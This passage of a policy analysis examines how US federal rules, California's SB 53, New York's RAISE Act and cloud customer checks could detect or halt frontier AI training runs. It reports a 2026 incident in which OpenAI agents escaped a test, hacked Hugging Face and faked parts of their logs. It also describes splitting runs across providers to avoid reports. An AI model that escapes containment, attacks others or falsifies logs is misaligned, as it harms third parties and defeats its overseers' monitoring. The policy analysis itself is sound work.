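The proposed rule was less explicit than the order about each cluster's location and computing power. The order required owners to report both, and BIS repeated this in its introduction to the rule, but the list of topics that BIS's questions had to cover includes neither. BIS would presumably have asked about them anyway, since the order required it to and its open-ended power to ask questions was broad enough.

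A larger problem is that owners had to report building or acquiring a cluster, but not who was using it. BIS might have learned that a cluster was in Indiana without learning whose model was training there. The order dealt with foreign tenants separately, in its provisions on cloud companies. Some clusters would also have been too small to report. A cluster with 60% of the threshold speed would have needed about 48 days to perform 10^26 FLOP at the same utilisation, and the developer would have had to report that run even though the owner did not have to report the cluster.

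BIS would have depended throughout on what companies chose to tell it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, proposed going further in its comment on the rule, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024). It called for a national registry of large collections of advanced chips, down to the individual processors. Data centres would report the type and number of their chips, chip makers would report large sales and the buyers, and developers would name the hardware they used for each run.

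The registry would have let BIS compare reports from companies with different interests. If a chip maker reported selling 120,000 chips to a company that reported owning 80,000, officials would have known to ask about the other 40,000. Naming the hardware used for each training run would also have linked each run to a cluster, which the proposed rule did not do.

But Chaudhry acknowledged that paper records become less accurate as owners resell chips. The institute therefore also asked for a plan to verify the registry more directly over time, using security features in the chips to confirm roughly where they are and how their owners use them. This is much more ambitious than the registry alone, which BIS could have started with forms and the sales records that companies already keep. Verification through the chips would need technical standards that BIS had not written.

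The institute's other requests would have helped the government learn of danger sooner. It wanted companies to report unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week of discovering them, because the next regular filing could be three months away. It also wanted a confidential channel for employees, who may be the government's only source on an unreported run if the developer owns the cluster and is hiding the run.

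### Objections to using the Defense Production Act

Congress had not passed a law on AI reporting, so BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. The Act's main powers allow a president to make companies fill government contracts first and to pay industry to expand production needed for national defence. Section 705 supports those powers by letting the president gather information through written reports, subpoenas, sworn testimony and the inspection of premises. BIS proposed to use only written reports for its AI rule, but the statute seems to also allow officials to inspect data centres.

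To use section 705, BIS had to connect the reports with national defence. It argued in the Federal Register that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were coming to depend on AI, so the government had to know which models American companies were building and whether those models were reliable and secure. It also wanted to prepare for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons. The reports were partly meant to determine "whether action is necessary to stimulate development" of these models. The legal case for collecting the information therefore rested largely on making sure the country had enough powerful AI, which makes it an awkward basis for halting development.

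Prominent Republicans called this use of the Act unlawful soon after Biden signed the order. Bullock treats a comment from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, as representative. The foundation argued that the Act is an emergency statute and that the government should not use it outside emergencies for purposes with no direct link to defence production. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he similarly warned that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses.

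The proposed rule was unusual because BIS had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of an industry, including one of artificial intelligence in 1994, while the rule would have required reports indefinitely. Bullock argues that nothing in the Act forbids continuous surveys, and that Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defence to include homeland security and critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have also used the Act well outside arms production, for example to keep natural gas flowing to California during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. Bullock thinks critics could reasonably call the rule bad policy but would struggle to show that it was illegal.

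Bullock seems to have the stronger argument about the statute's wording, although no court ruled on it. Probably only a company required to report could have sued, and the companies that commented did not object in principle. The critics' argument would have been stronger if the government had later used the reports against a developer. BIS said it needed the information to support the defence industry, and a company facing an order to halt its training run could fairly have asked how a halt would do that.

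OpenAI tried to settle the point in advance by asking BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", a phrase from the order. If BIS had accepted, officials would have struggled to justify using a company's report to halt its work. They might have argued that an unsafe model falls outside the phrase, but the words "continuous availability" would have weighed against that argument.

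The Act's maximum fine for refusing to provide information is also small, at $10,000 according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A bill before the House would raise it to $100,000. Neither fine would deter a company that could afford a run of this size and had decided to hide it. The possibility of criminal charges, which Bullock also mentions, might have mattered more to the executives who signed the reports.

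The Act also requires the government to keep the answers confidential, unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. This made it easier for companies to be frank about security. It also meant the government could not routinely have shown other countries the reports as evidence that American developers had stopped.

### Revocation and what followed

BIS stopped taking comments on the rule on 11 October 2024. In an article last edited later that month, Bullock wrote that BIS would probably put some version of the rule into effect soon, unless the next administration changed course. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

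The proposed rule never became binding. It is unclear what happened to the answers to the January 2024 survey. The public would not normally see them, because the Defense Production Act's confidentiality rules apply to them with or without the order. They would also be of limited use now, since they describe companies' plans from almost three years ago.

The revocation did not change section 705, so a president could order a new survey without a new law, provided that the Act is still in force. Most of the Act's powers, including section 705, expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed in October and November 2025. A section of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) describes the stopgap budget law that included this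 section and took effect in early September. The House bill that would raise the fines would also extend the Act to September 2031. It passed its committee 41 to 0 in April 2026.

The Act has critics despite the bill's support in committee. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that the Act has become a general-purpose tool that presidents of both parties use to subsidise favoured industries. Grabow objects to the spending rather than to surveys, but shares the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's worry that "national defence" has come to mean almost anything.

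The Trump administration has since returned to frontier AI with a voluntary arrangement. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier outline had a 90-day window, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The final text expressly rules out any licensing or advance clearance requirement.

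This review is a poor substitute for section 4.2 as a way to help stop a training run, because it happens after the model is finished. The government selects models by their ability to carry out cyberattacks, which it judges from classified tests, rather than by training compute. It does not learn where the clusters are, and a developer can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out. The review might still tell officials more about what a model can do than a company's own test reports would have, because they could test the model themselves.

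Another order, from 2025, may lead to a mandatory federal standard. It directs the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025). Such a standard would override conflicting state laws, so states could lose reports they now receive. It would be more useful to a federal government interested in halting frontier AI development if it covered training runs and clusters, but the order does not specify whether it would.

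Congress has not filled the gap either. A House bill introduced on 25 June 2026 would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026)). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, including one that would require transparency, incident reporting and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. None had reached the House floor (Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

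As of December 2026, no federal law required developers to report large training runs in advance or owners to report large clusters. A law requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities would help less with detection than the revoked order did, because a developer usually has to train a model before it can find out what the model can do.

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). These disclosures could show officials that a company's progress was speeding up before its next large training run began. Officials would still need something like the cluster reports to find the machines.

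## Safety plans and incident reports under California law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires AI developers to publish safety plans, describe their models on release and report certain incidents to the state. Nearly all of these duties concern what happens once a model exists, whereas the revoked federal order covered what companies planned to train.

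### Who has to do what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the federal order. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes, so a company could not stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages, as it might have done under the Commerce Department's proposal. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or who has started training one and intends to use that much computation. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, the San Francisco Public Press listed five companies that met both the computation and revenue criteria: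 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

Under the revenue test, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few sales could train one of the world's largest models without becoming a large frontier developer. It would have to publish a short description of the model on release and report critical safety incidents, but it would not need a safety plan. The Act's fines, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers, so the start-up would not risk a fine for failing to publish the description or report an incident.

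Large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it responds to incidents. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill sets no specific standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks.

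The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, but the law does not require a similar description for the decision to start training. If a company voluntarily promised in its framework to pause training at some level of danger, breaking that promise would be a violation. The company could also rewrite the framework, provided it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

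When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with the release date, intended uses, restrictions and similar facts. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The report does not have to include how much compute was used for training or where the training took place. Companies can redact trade secrets if they describe what they removed and why. The San Francisco Public Press notes that the state has no authority to review the redactions.

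### From the start of training to the first report

Starting a large training run does not by itself trigger any of these duties. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations on the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples would last 145 days. If a large developer started it on 1 March, it would end on 24 July. The developer would have no new duties under California law in March. It would already have a framework, which it must review once a year but does not have to revise for each model. If it released the model in November, the transparency report would appear eight months after training began.

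The state might learn of the model somewhat earlier through another duty. Large developers must summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models and send the summary to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's disaster response. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another "reasonable schedule". If the company's staff began using the new model in August and the company assessed the risks, a summary could reach the state at the end of September, nearly ten weeks after the run finished. It could arrive during the run only if staff were already using an intermediate copy.

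These summaries cover models that a company never sells, which the EU's notification duty largely does not. A large developer that kept a parent model in-house and sold only a smaller model distilled from it would still have to send California a summary of any assessment of the risks of using the parent internally. This matters because companies often use their most capable models themselves before anyone else can.

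The summaries would provide little information useful for a halt, though. They concern risk, and the Act does not require them to include a model's training compute, the cluster or the company's plans for its successor. Within the Office, only staff with a specific need to know may read them. The Act expressly lets the state share incident reports and employees' reports with the federal government, but that provision does not mention the internal-use summaries. A federal government that wanted to stop a developer might therefore have trouble getting the one Californian document that deals with unreleased models.

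### What counts as a critical safety incident

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The Act recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
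- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic only if the model is also doing one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

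If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an unreleased model and nobody has yet come to harm, the developer does not have to report the theft. The weights might be worth more than $1 billion, but the theft does not seem to fit the second category, because people carried it out, not the model. An earlier draft of the bill would have covered thefts that could lead to safety risks. According to the San Francisco Public Press, a small change on 5 September 2025, a week before the final votes, limited the duty to thefts that end in injury or death. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute objected that stolen weights should be "a huge, huge red flag for authorities", since the theft makes the later injuries possible. An unreported theft would also undermine a halt, since the government might not know that a second copy existed.

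It is harder to say whether the law requires a report when a model escapes from a test environment. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. With no known deaths or injuries, and no sign of a billion-dollar loss, only the fourth category could have applied. It arguably did, because the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But the episode would also have to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer judges that first, because it decides whether to file.

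In the third example, engineers test an intermediate copy of the model on day 20 of the 145-day training run and find that it gives expert-level help with biological weapons. Nobody has used it for that, and it has not deceived anyone, so none of the four categories applies. Even if it had deceived its developer, the company might have a defence, because the Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and by day 20 this one would have had about 7 × 10^25. Read literally, the definition does not cover the model until day 29, although its developer became a frontier developer on the first day.

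A halt would be most useful at this point, because the danger is known and one company still has sole control of the weights. But California would probably learn of the danger months later, from an internal-use summary or a transparency report.

The deadlines are also slow compared with training. In 15 days, the same cluster would perform about 5 × 10^25 operations, half of what it takes to make a frontier model. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But this shorter deadline applies only if the event is already a critical safety incident. Under the law's wording, a theft of weights that seemed likely to lead to deaths the following week would not qualify.

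### Protection for employees who report

Employees could fill some of these gaps. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who tells the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. In the weapons example, a covered employee could lawfully tell the Attorney General on day 20, even though the company could stay silent. An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for an injunction and legal costs. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

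SB 53's whistleblower protection covers few people, because it applies only to employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility, and contractors are among those left out. The people who know most about where a training run is happening, such as the engineers who operate the cluster, may well not be covered either. California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report a violation of SB 53. But a large run that nobody outside the company knows about is not a violation, so the general law would not help an engineer who wanted to report one.

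The Act uses a wider definition of a critical safety incident for covered employees. That definition includes a theft of weights that causes property damage. It affects only which jobs bring an employee under the protection, and does not widen the company's duty to report.

### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

California's legislature had tried to go further a year earlier with SB 1047, also by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to have the means for a full shutdown in place before they began training. It would also have required annual outside audits. According to the Legislature's digest, the Attorney General could have demanded the unredacted audit reports and would have received compliance statements and safety incident reports.

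Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after 165 companies and organisations had registered opposition. Eight members of Congress from California had also written to him, calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical". Its successor, SB 53, kept the transparency requirements but dropped the shutdown duty and the audits.

A shutdown duty would have helped the state enforce a halt, which no part of SB 53 does directly. Ending a training run is not hard in itself, since engineers can stop the job. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses use through several cloud companies is harder, and a developer that had never prepared for this might say it could not act quickly. With the duty in place, the state could have expected developers to have the means to shut down, and the audits might have revealed whether those means worked.

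But the developer would have controlled the switch. However good the shutdown procedure was, the government would still have needed legal grounds to order its use, and would have had to know that training was under way.

The OpenAI hack reopened the argument about the veto. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said that mandatory audits could have helped prevent such events. Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right, but his claim is plausible because SB 1047 had more ways to trigger a report. It is much less clear whether a report or an audit would have stopped agents that OpenAI failed to contain. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the eight members of Congress, said they did not regret their opposition, and Khanna argued that the federal government should regulate this instead.

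### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after agreeing on amendments with legislators, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the law into line with California's (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

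| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the state agrees to |
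| Registration of large developers | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Largest fine for reporting failures | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| New whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Power to add reporting duties by regulation | None in the Act | Yes |

New York's 72-hour deadline is an improvement, but it applies to the same events as California's. The version that the legislature passed required companies to report incidents that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced this requirement with California's four categories almost word for word. A theft of weights that injured nobody would therefore not have to be reported in either state.

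In New York, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model there, even in part. California requires no filing before training. New York's requirement falls well short of a licence, because the state does not approve anything and one statement can cover every model the company trains for two years. The statement identifies the company, its owners, its offices and three contacts. It would give a government a name and telephone number for delivering an order to halt, but would not show whether the company was training a model. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is too small to matter to any of these companies.

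The power to make regulations may matter more in the long run. The new office that will administer New York's law, inside the Department of Financial Services, can consider further reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. That seems broad enough to include notice of planned training runs, at least for models with a connection to New York. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the Act's definitions, taking into account whether a company can tell before training that the law covers it. Only the legislature can act on those recommendations.

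### The first year in practice

Developers send incident reports and internal-use summaries through a portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where members of the public can also report incidents. Outsiders cannot see how many reports or summaries Cal OES has received. Both are exempt from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) noted that even legislators and the governor may receive redacted versions. Cal OES's first annual report on incidents, with anonymous and aggregated figures, is not due until 2027 and need not cover the internal-use summaries.

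Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Before the law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that with no systematic way to verify compliance, the state would depend on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions.

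In September 2026 an outside watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including assessments of losing control of the models (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group had compared OpenAI's commitments with what the company published. If the group is correct, OpenAI may have broken its own framework and could face a fine of up to $1 million.

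After the Hugging Face hack, the state used a subpoena to get information from OpenAI. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced it in late September as part of a formal investigation (California Attorney General (2026), in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). In November he sued the company, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). A subpoena can require a company to provide far more information than SB 53's short incident form, but the state has to know what to ask about. In this case, OpenAI had itself disclosed the hack. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observed at the end of November that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such events.

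OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, makes a more detailed case for better incident reporting. Its many contributors include people now working for the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI. The report describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. This is a fair defence of a first law, though it depends on there being time to pass another. Illinois and New York have both followed SB 53's example.

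### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal law overrides SB 53 wherever the two conflict. SB 53 also allows the Office of Emergency Services to let companies follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, even if California never receives the federal reports. New York's law has a similar option, but companies that use it must send the state copies of their federal reports.

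Congress has not yet passed a law that overrides either. In 2025 it rejected a proposed ban on state AI regulation, and later that year 36 state attorneys general opposed another attempt to include one in the annual defence bill (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*). On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, the source of the proposed federal disclosure standard mentioned earlier. The order also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding.

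But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has made this argument at every stage. The task force has to persuade a court that a particular law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Its first prominent target was Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced that law with a weaker one in May 2026 before any court had ruled. Federal pressure may therefore have weakened the law without settling the legal question. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace laws like Colorado's where they conflict. Butler's group also disputes that the agency has this power.

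A federal statute would be a much greater threat to SB 53. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of SB 53, and it is unclear whether "new" would spare a law already in force. In return, the bill would create federal duties in the same areas and, according to BillTrack50, let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

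For a government interested in halting AI development, that could be a good trade, since a state report is of little use if nobody who reads it can order a stop. But the bill has not left committee, and its terms are changing. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. On 19 November, Trahan published an explanation of the bill that calls for "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. California could then keep SB 53 where it is stricter and add a duty to report large training runs before they begin, though it probably could do neither under the July text.

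## Identifying the customers of cloud computing providers

Whereas the EU and California require reports from the company that develops a model, the US cloud proposal would require them from the company that rents out the computers. The cloud company already knows much of what a government would otherwise have to ask the developer, and it can itself stop the work by cutting off the developer's access.

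### Rented computers as a point of control

A cloud company that rents 50,000 chips to a developer knows which building the chips are in, which account is using them and who pays the bill. It can also suspend the account, which cuts off the developer's engineers and stops the job. Suspending the account is more precise than cutting the electricity to a shared site.

The cluster reports under Executive Order 14110 would not have shown who was using a large cluster, but cloud companies' customer records could. These records would also come from someone other than the developer, although several cloud companies are not neutral because they have invested in the developers they rent to. Customer records would not cover a company that trains on its own machines, as Google can.

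### From hackers to training runs

The proposal started as a measure against hackers. In *Executive Order 13984* (2021), signed on the last full day of his first term, President Trump said that foreign hackers rented American servers and moved on before investigators could get the records. He gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose rules that would make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and would let the Secretary cut off foreign users involved in hacking. The order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency.

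The deadline passed in July 2021. That September the Commerce Department asked the public how it should write the rules and received 21 comments. It had not proposed any rules by October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed it to add a requirement to report foreign customers who train large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the combined proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January 2024, three days after it sent its survey to AI developers.

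The customer identification requirement applies to "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. The definition includes free trials, and BIS interpreted it broadly enough to include proxy services and content delivery networks, which have little to do with training AI.

### Identity checks on foreign customers

Every American provider would need a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have to collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and find out where the customer will use the service. It would also record the IP addresses the customer uses to manage the account. Trump's order had called for national identification numbers too, but BIS dropped that requirement as unduly burdensome. If the customer is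 a company, the provider would have to identify its beneficial owners, the people who own at least 25% of it or exercise "substantial control" over it.

Providers could choose how to verify this information, as long as they formed a reasonable belief about who the customer was. They would have to keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would need programmes of the same standard. An American provider that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

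None of the rules apply to an account once the provider establishes that the customer and all its beneficial owners are "US persons". The term covers the same people and organisations as BIS's proposed quarterly reporting rule.

Each year a provider would have certified its identity-check programme and sent BIS a description of its procedures, its number of customers, a list of its foreign resellers and details of foreign accounts it had failed to verify. The names of verified customers would have stayed with the provider, so BIS would have had no register of customers and what they rented. An official looking for a particular customer would first have had to work out which provider held the record.

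### Reports on foreign training runs

The second part of the proposal would give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) customers' names. A provider would have to file a report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large AI model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS would infer it from wilful avoidance of the facts. A cloud company therefore could not escape the reporting requirement by renting out an enormous cluster without asking questions.

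The proposal contains no compute threshold. BIS planned to set the technical conditions later, in separate interpretive rules, and said these conditions might include the amount of compute used for pre-training.

Its examples of reportable deals go well beyond ordinary rental. In one, an American company invests in a foreign company, pays partly in computing credits, and has reason to believe the foreign company will use them to train such a model. In another, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in a third company's building. The company doing the training, not the owner of the building, has to report the deal.

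The report would give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of chip. It would also describe any theft of weights in the past four years and how the customer protects the weights. The dates would be especially useful for a halt, and an EU notice need not include them. The provider would have to state where the training request comes from, but not where the chips are. BIS could ask for the address in a follow-up, which the provider would have to answer within 15 days.

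The provider would have to file the first report within 15 days of the transaction, or of learning about it. If the customer rented through a foreign reseller, the reseller would have 15 days to tell the American provider, which would have to get the report to BIS within 30 days of the transaction. For the 29-day run from the earlier examples, the deadlines would be as follows.

| How the customer rents the cluster | Latest date for the report | Progress of the run by then |
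|---|---|---|
| Directly, signing a month before training starts | 15 days after signing | Not yet started |
| Directly, starting on the day of signing | Day 15 | About half complete |
| Through a foreign reseller, starting on the day of signing | Day 30 | Finished the day before |

Customers who want 100,000 chips usually have to arrange it well in advance, so the first row is probably the most realistic. But a customer that already had the chips for another purpose could switch them to training, and then the clock would start only when the provider found out.

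### Special measures against foreign users

The third part of the proposal would let the Secretary of Commerce cut customers off, a power that neither the EU's notification duty nor SB 53 contains. Through "special measures", the Secretary could prohibit American providers from opening or maintaining accounts for a named foreign person, or for foreign persons in a named country, or could impose conditions instead of a ban. A measure would last up to a year, and the Secretary could extend it.

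The Secretary would first have to consult other departments and find reasonable grounds to conclude that the person had a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of offering services that others used for it. For a country, the Secretary would have to find that a significant number of people there do so. Trump's order defines malicious cyber activity as unauthorised activity that seeks to compromise computers, networks or the information on them. Training a very large model on rented chips does not meet that definition, even if the model is dangerous. A ban on a whole country would include its AI developers, but the Secretary would still have to justify it by malicious cyber activity there.

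The proposal offers a less direct way to intervene in a training run. BIS could review a provider's compliance if it thought a foreign person was likely to use the service to train a large model of the kind that must be reported. It could then recommend measures against that risk, or examine the transaction under the Commerce Department's existing powers over technology supply chains, which allow the department to prohibit some transactions.

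It is unclear how soon a special measure would take effect. BIS's introduction to the proposal says that a decision would take effect 30 days after publication. The text of the rule says that the Secretary would impose the measure immediately, but that no provider would have to act on it for 180 days. The 180 days may be a drafting mistake, because Trump's order uses the same period only to delay the first use of the power after the identity rules become final. The difference matters for a training run because the 100,000-chip cluster would perform about 10^26 FLOP in 30 days, but 6.2 × 10^26 in 180 days, which is more than the largest known run used.

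The penalties would give providers good reason to obey. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $100 million rental, the maximum would be $200 million, compared with $10,000 under the Defense Production Act. Wilful violations could also bring up to 20 years in prison.

But none of this would apply to American developers. If Anthropic trained its next model on Amazon's machines, Amazon would not have to verify Anthropic's identity or report the run, and the Secretary could not use special measures to close the account. All five companies that met California's criteria for a large frontier developer in 2025 are American, so the scheme would not cover most of the training runs the US government would need to halt.

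### What a provider can tell about a customer's work

A provider can rule out most of its customers from billing records alone. The Commission's hardware formula gives the most computation that a rental could produce if every chip ran at its peak speed throughout. For 20,000 chips at 10^15 FLOP per second over 30 days, that is

20,000 × 10^15 × 2.6 × 10^6 = 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This customer cannot have completed a training run of 10^26 operations on those chips, whatever software it used. A customer with 100,000 chips for 90 days could have performed up to 7.8 × 10^26 operations, enough to train a frontier model, but it might equally have used the chips to answer chatbot users' questions.

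To tell training from ordinary use, the provider has to look at how the customer uses the chips. Large-scale pre-training tends to keep all of them busy day and night and to produce heavy traffic between them, while a public chatbot's load rises and falls with its users' activity. The provider can see these patterns in power use and network traffic without reading the customer's data. The patterns are suggestive at best, because in some post-training the model generates huge numbers of answers and learns from the good ones, which looks partly like training and partly like ordinary use. A customer that wanted to hide a training run could also try to disguise its pattern.

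A cloud provider normally cannot see what a customer's model is learning or how capable it is, because the customer controls the operating system, storage and applications. The provider can see more with a managed service, where it runs some of the system itself, than with "bare-metal" servers, where one customer has the whole machine.

BIS did not prescribe a way to detect training, but providers would have had to describe whatever tools they used. BIS also asked the public which warning signs should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a reportable model. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked BIS to clarify the monitoring provisions. For very large customers, the best evidence is probably the contract and the negotiations that led to it, because a customer who needs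 100,000 chips on one fast network has to explain that to a salesperson.

### Splitting a run across accounts and clouds

A customer can avoid having to explain a large training run by splitting it among cloud providers. Suppose a foreign developer divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into three stages and rents a 100,000-chip cluster from a different provider for each. After about ten days on one cluster, the developer saves the weights, copies them to the next and continues training. Each provider supplies about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the reporting threshold were 10^26 FLOP, no provider would have to file a report unless it had reason to know about the other two rentals.

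BIS could compare customers across providers to catch one that had spread its accounts among them, but the annual certifications would not give BIS the customers' names. Identity checks would work better against a customer that opened ten accounts with a single provider, because the provider could notice that the accounts had the same owner. The accounts' computers would also have to be on the same fast network to train one model together.

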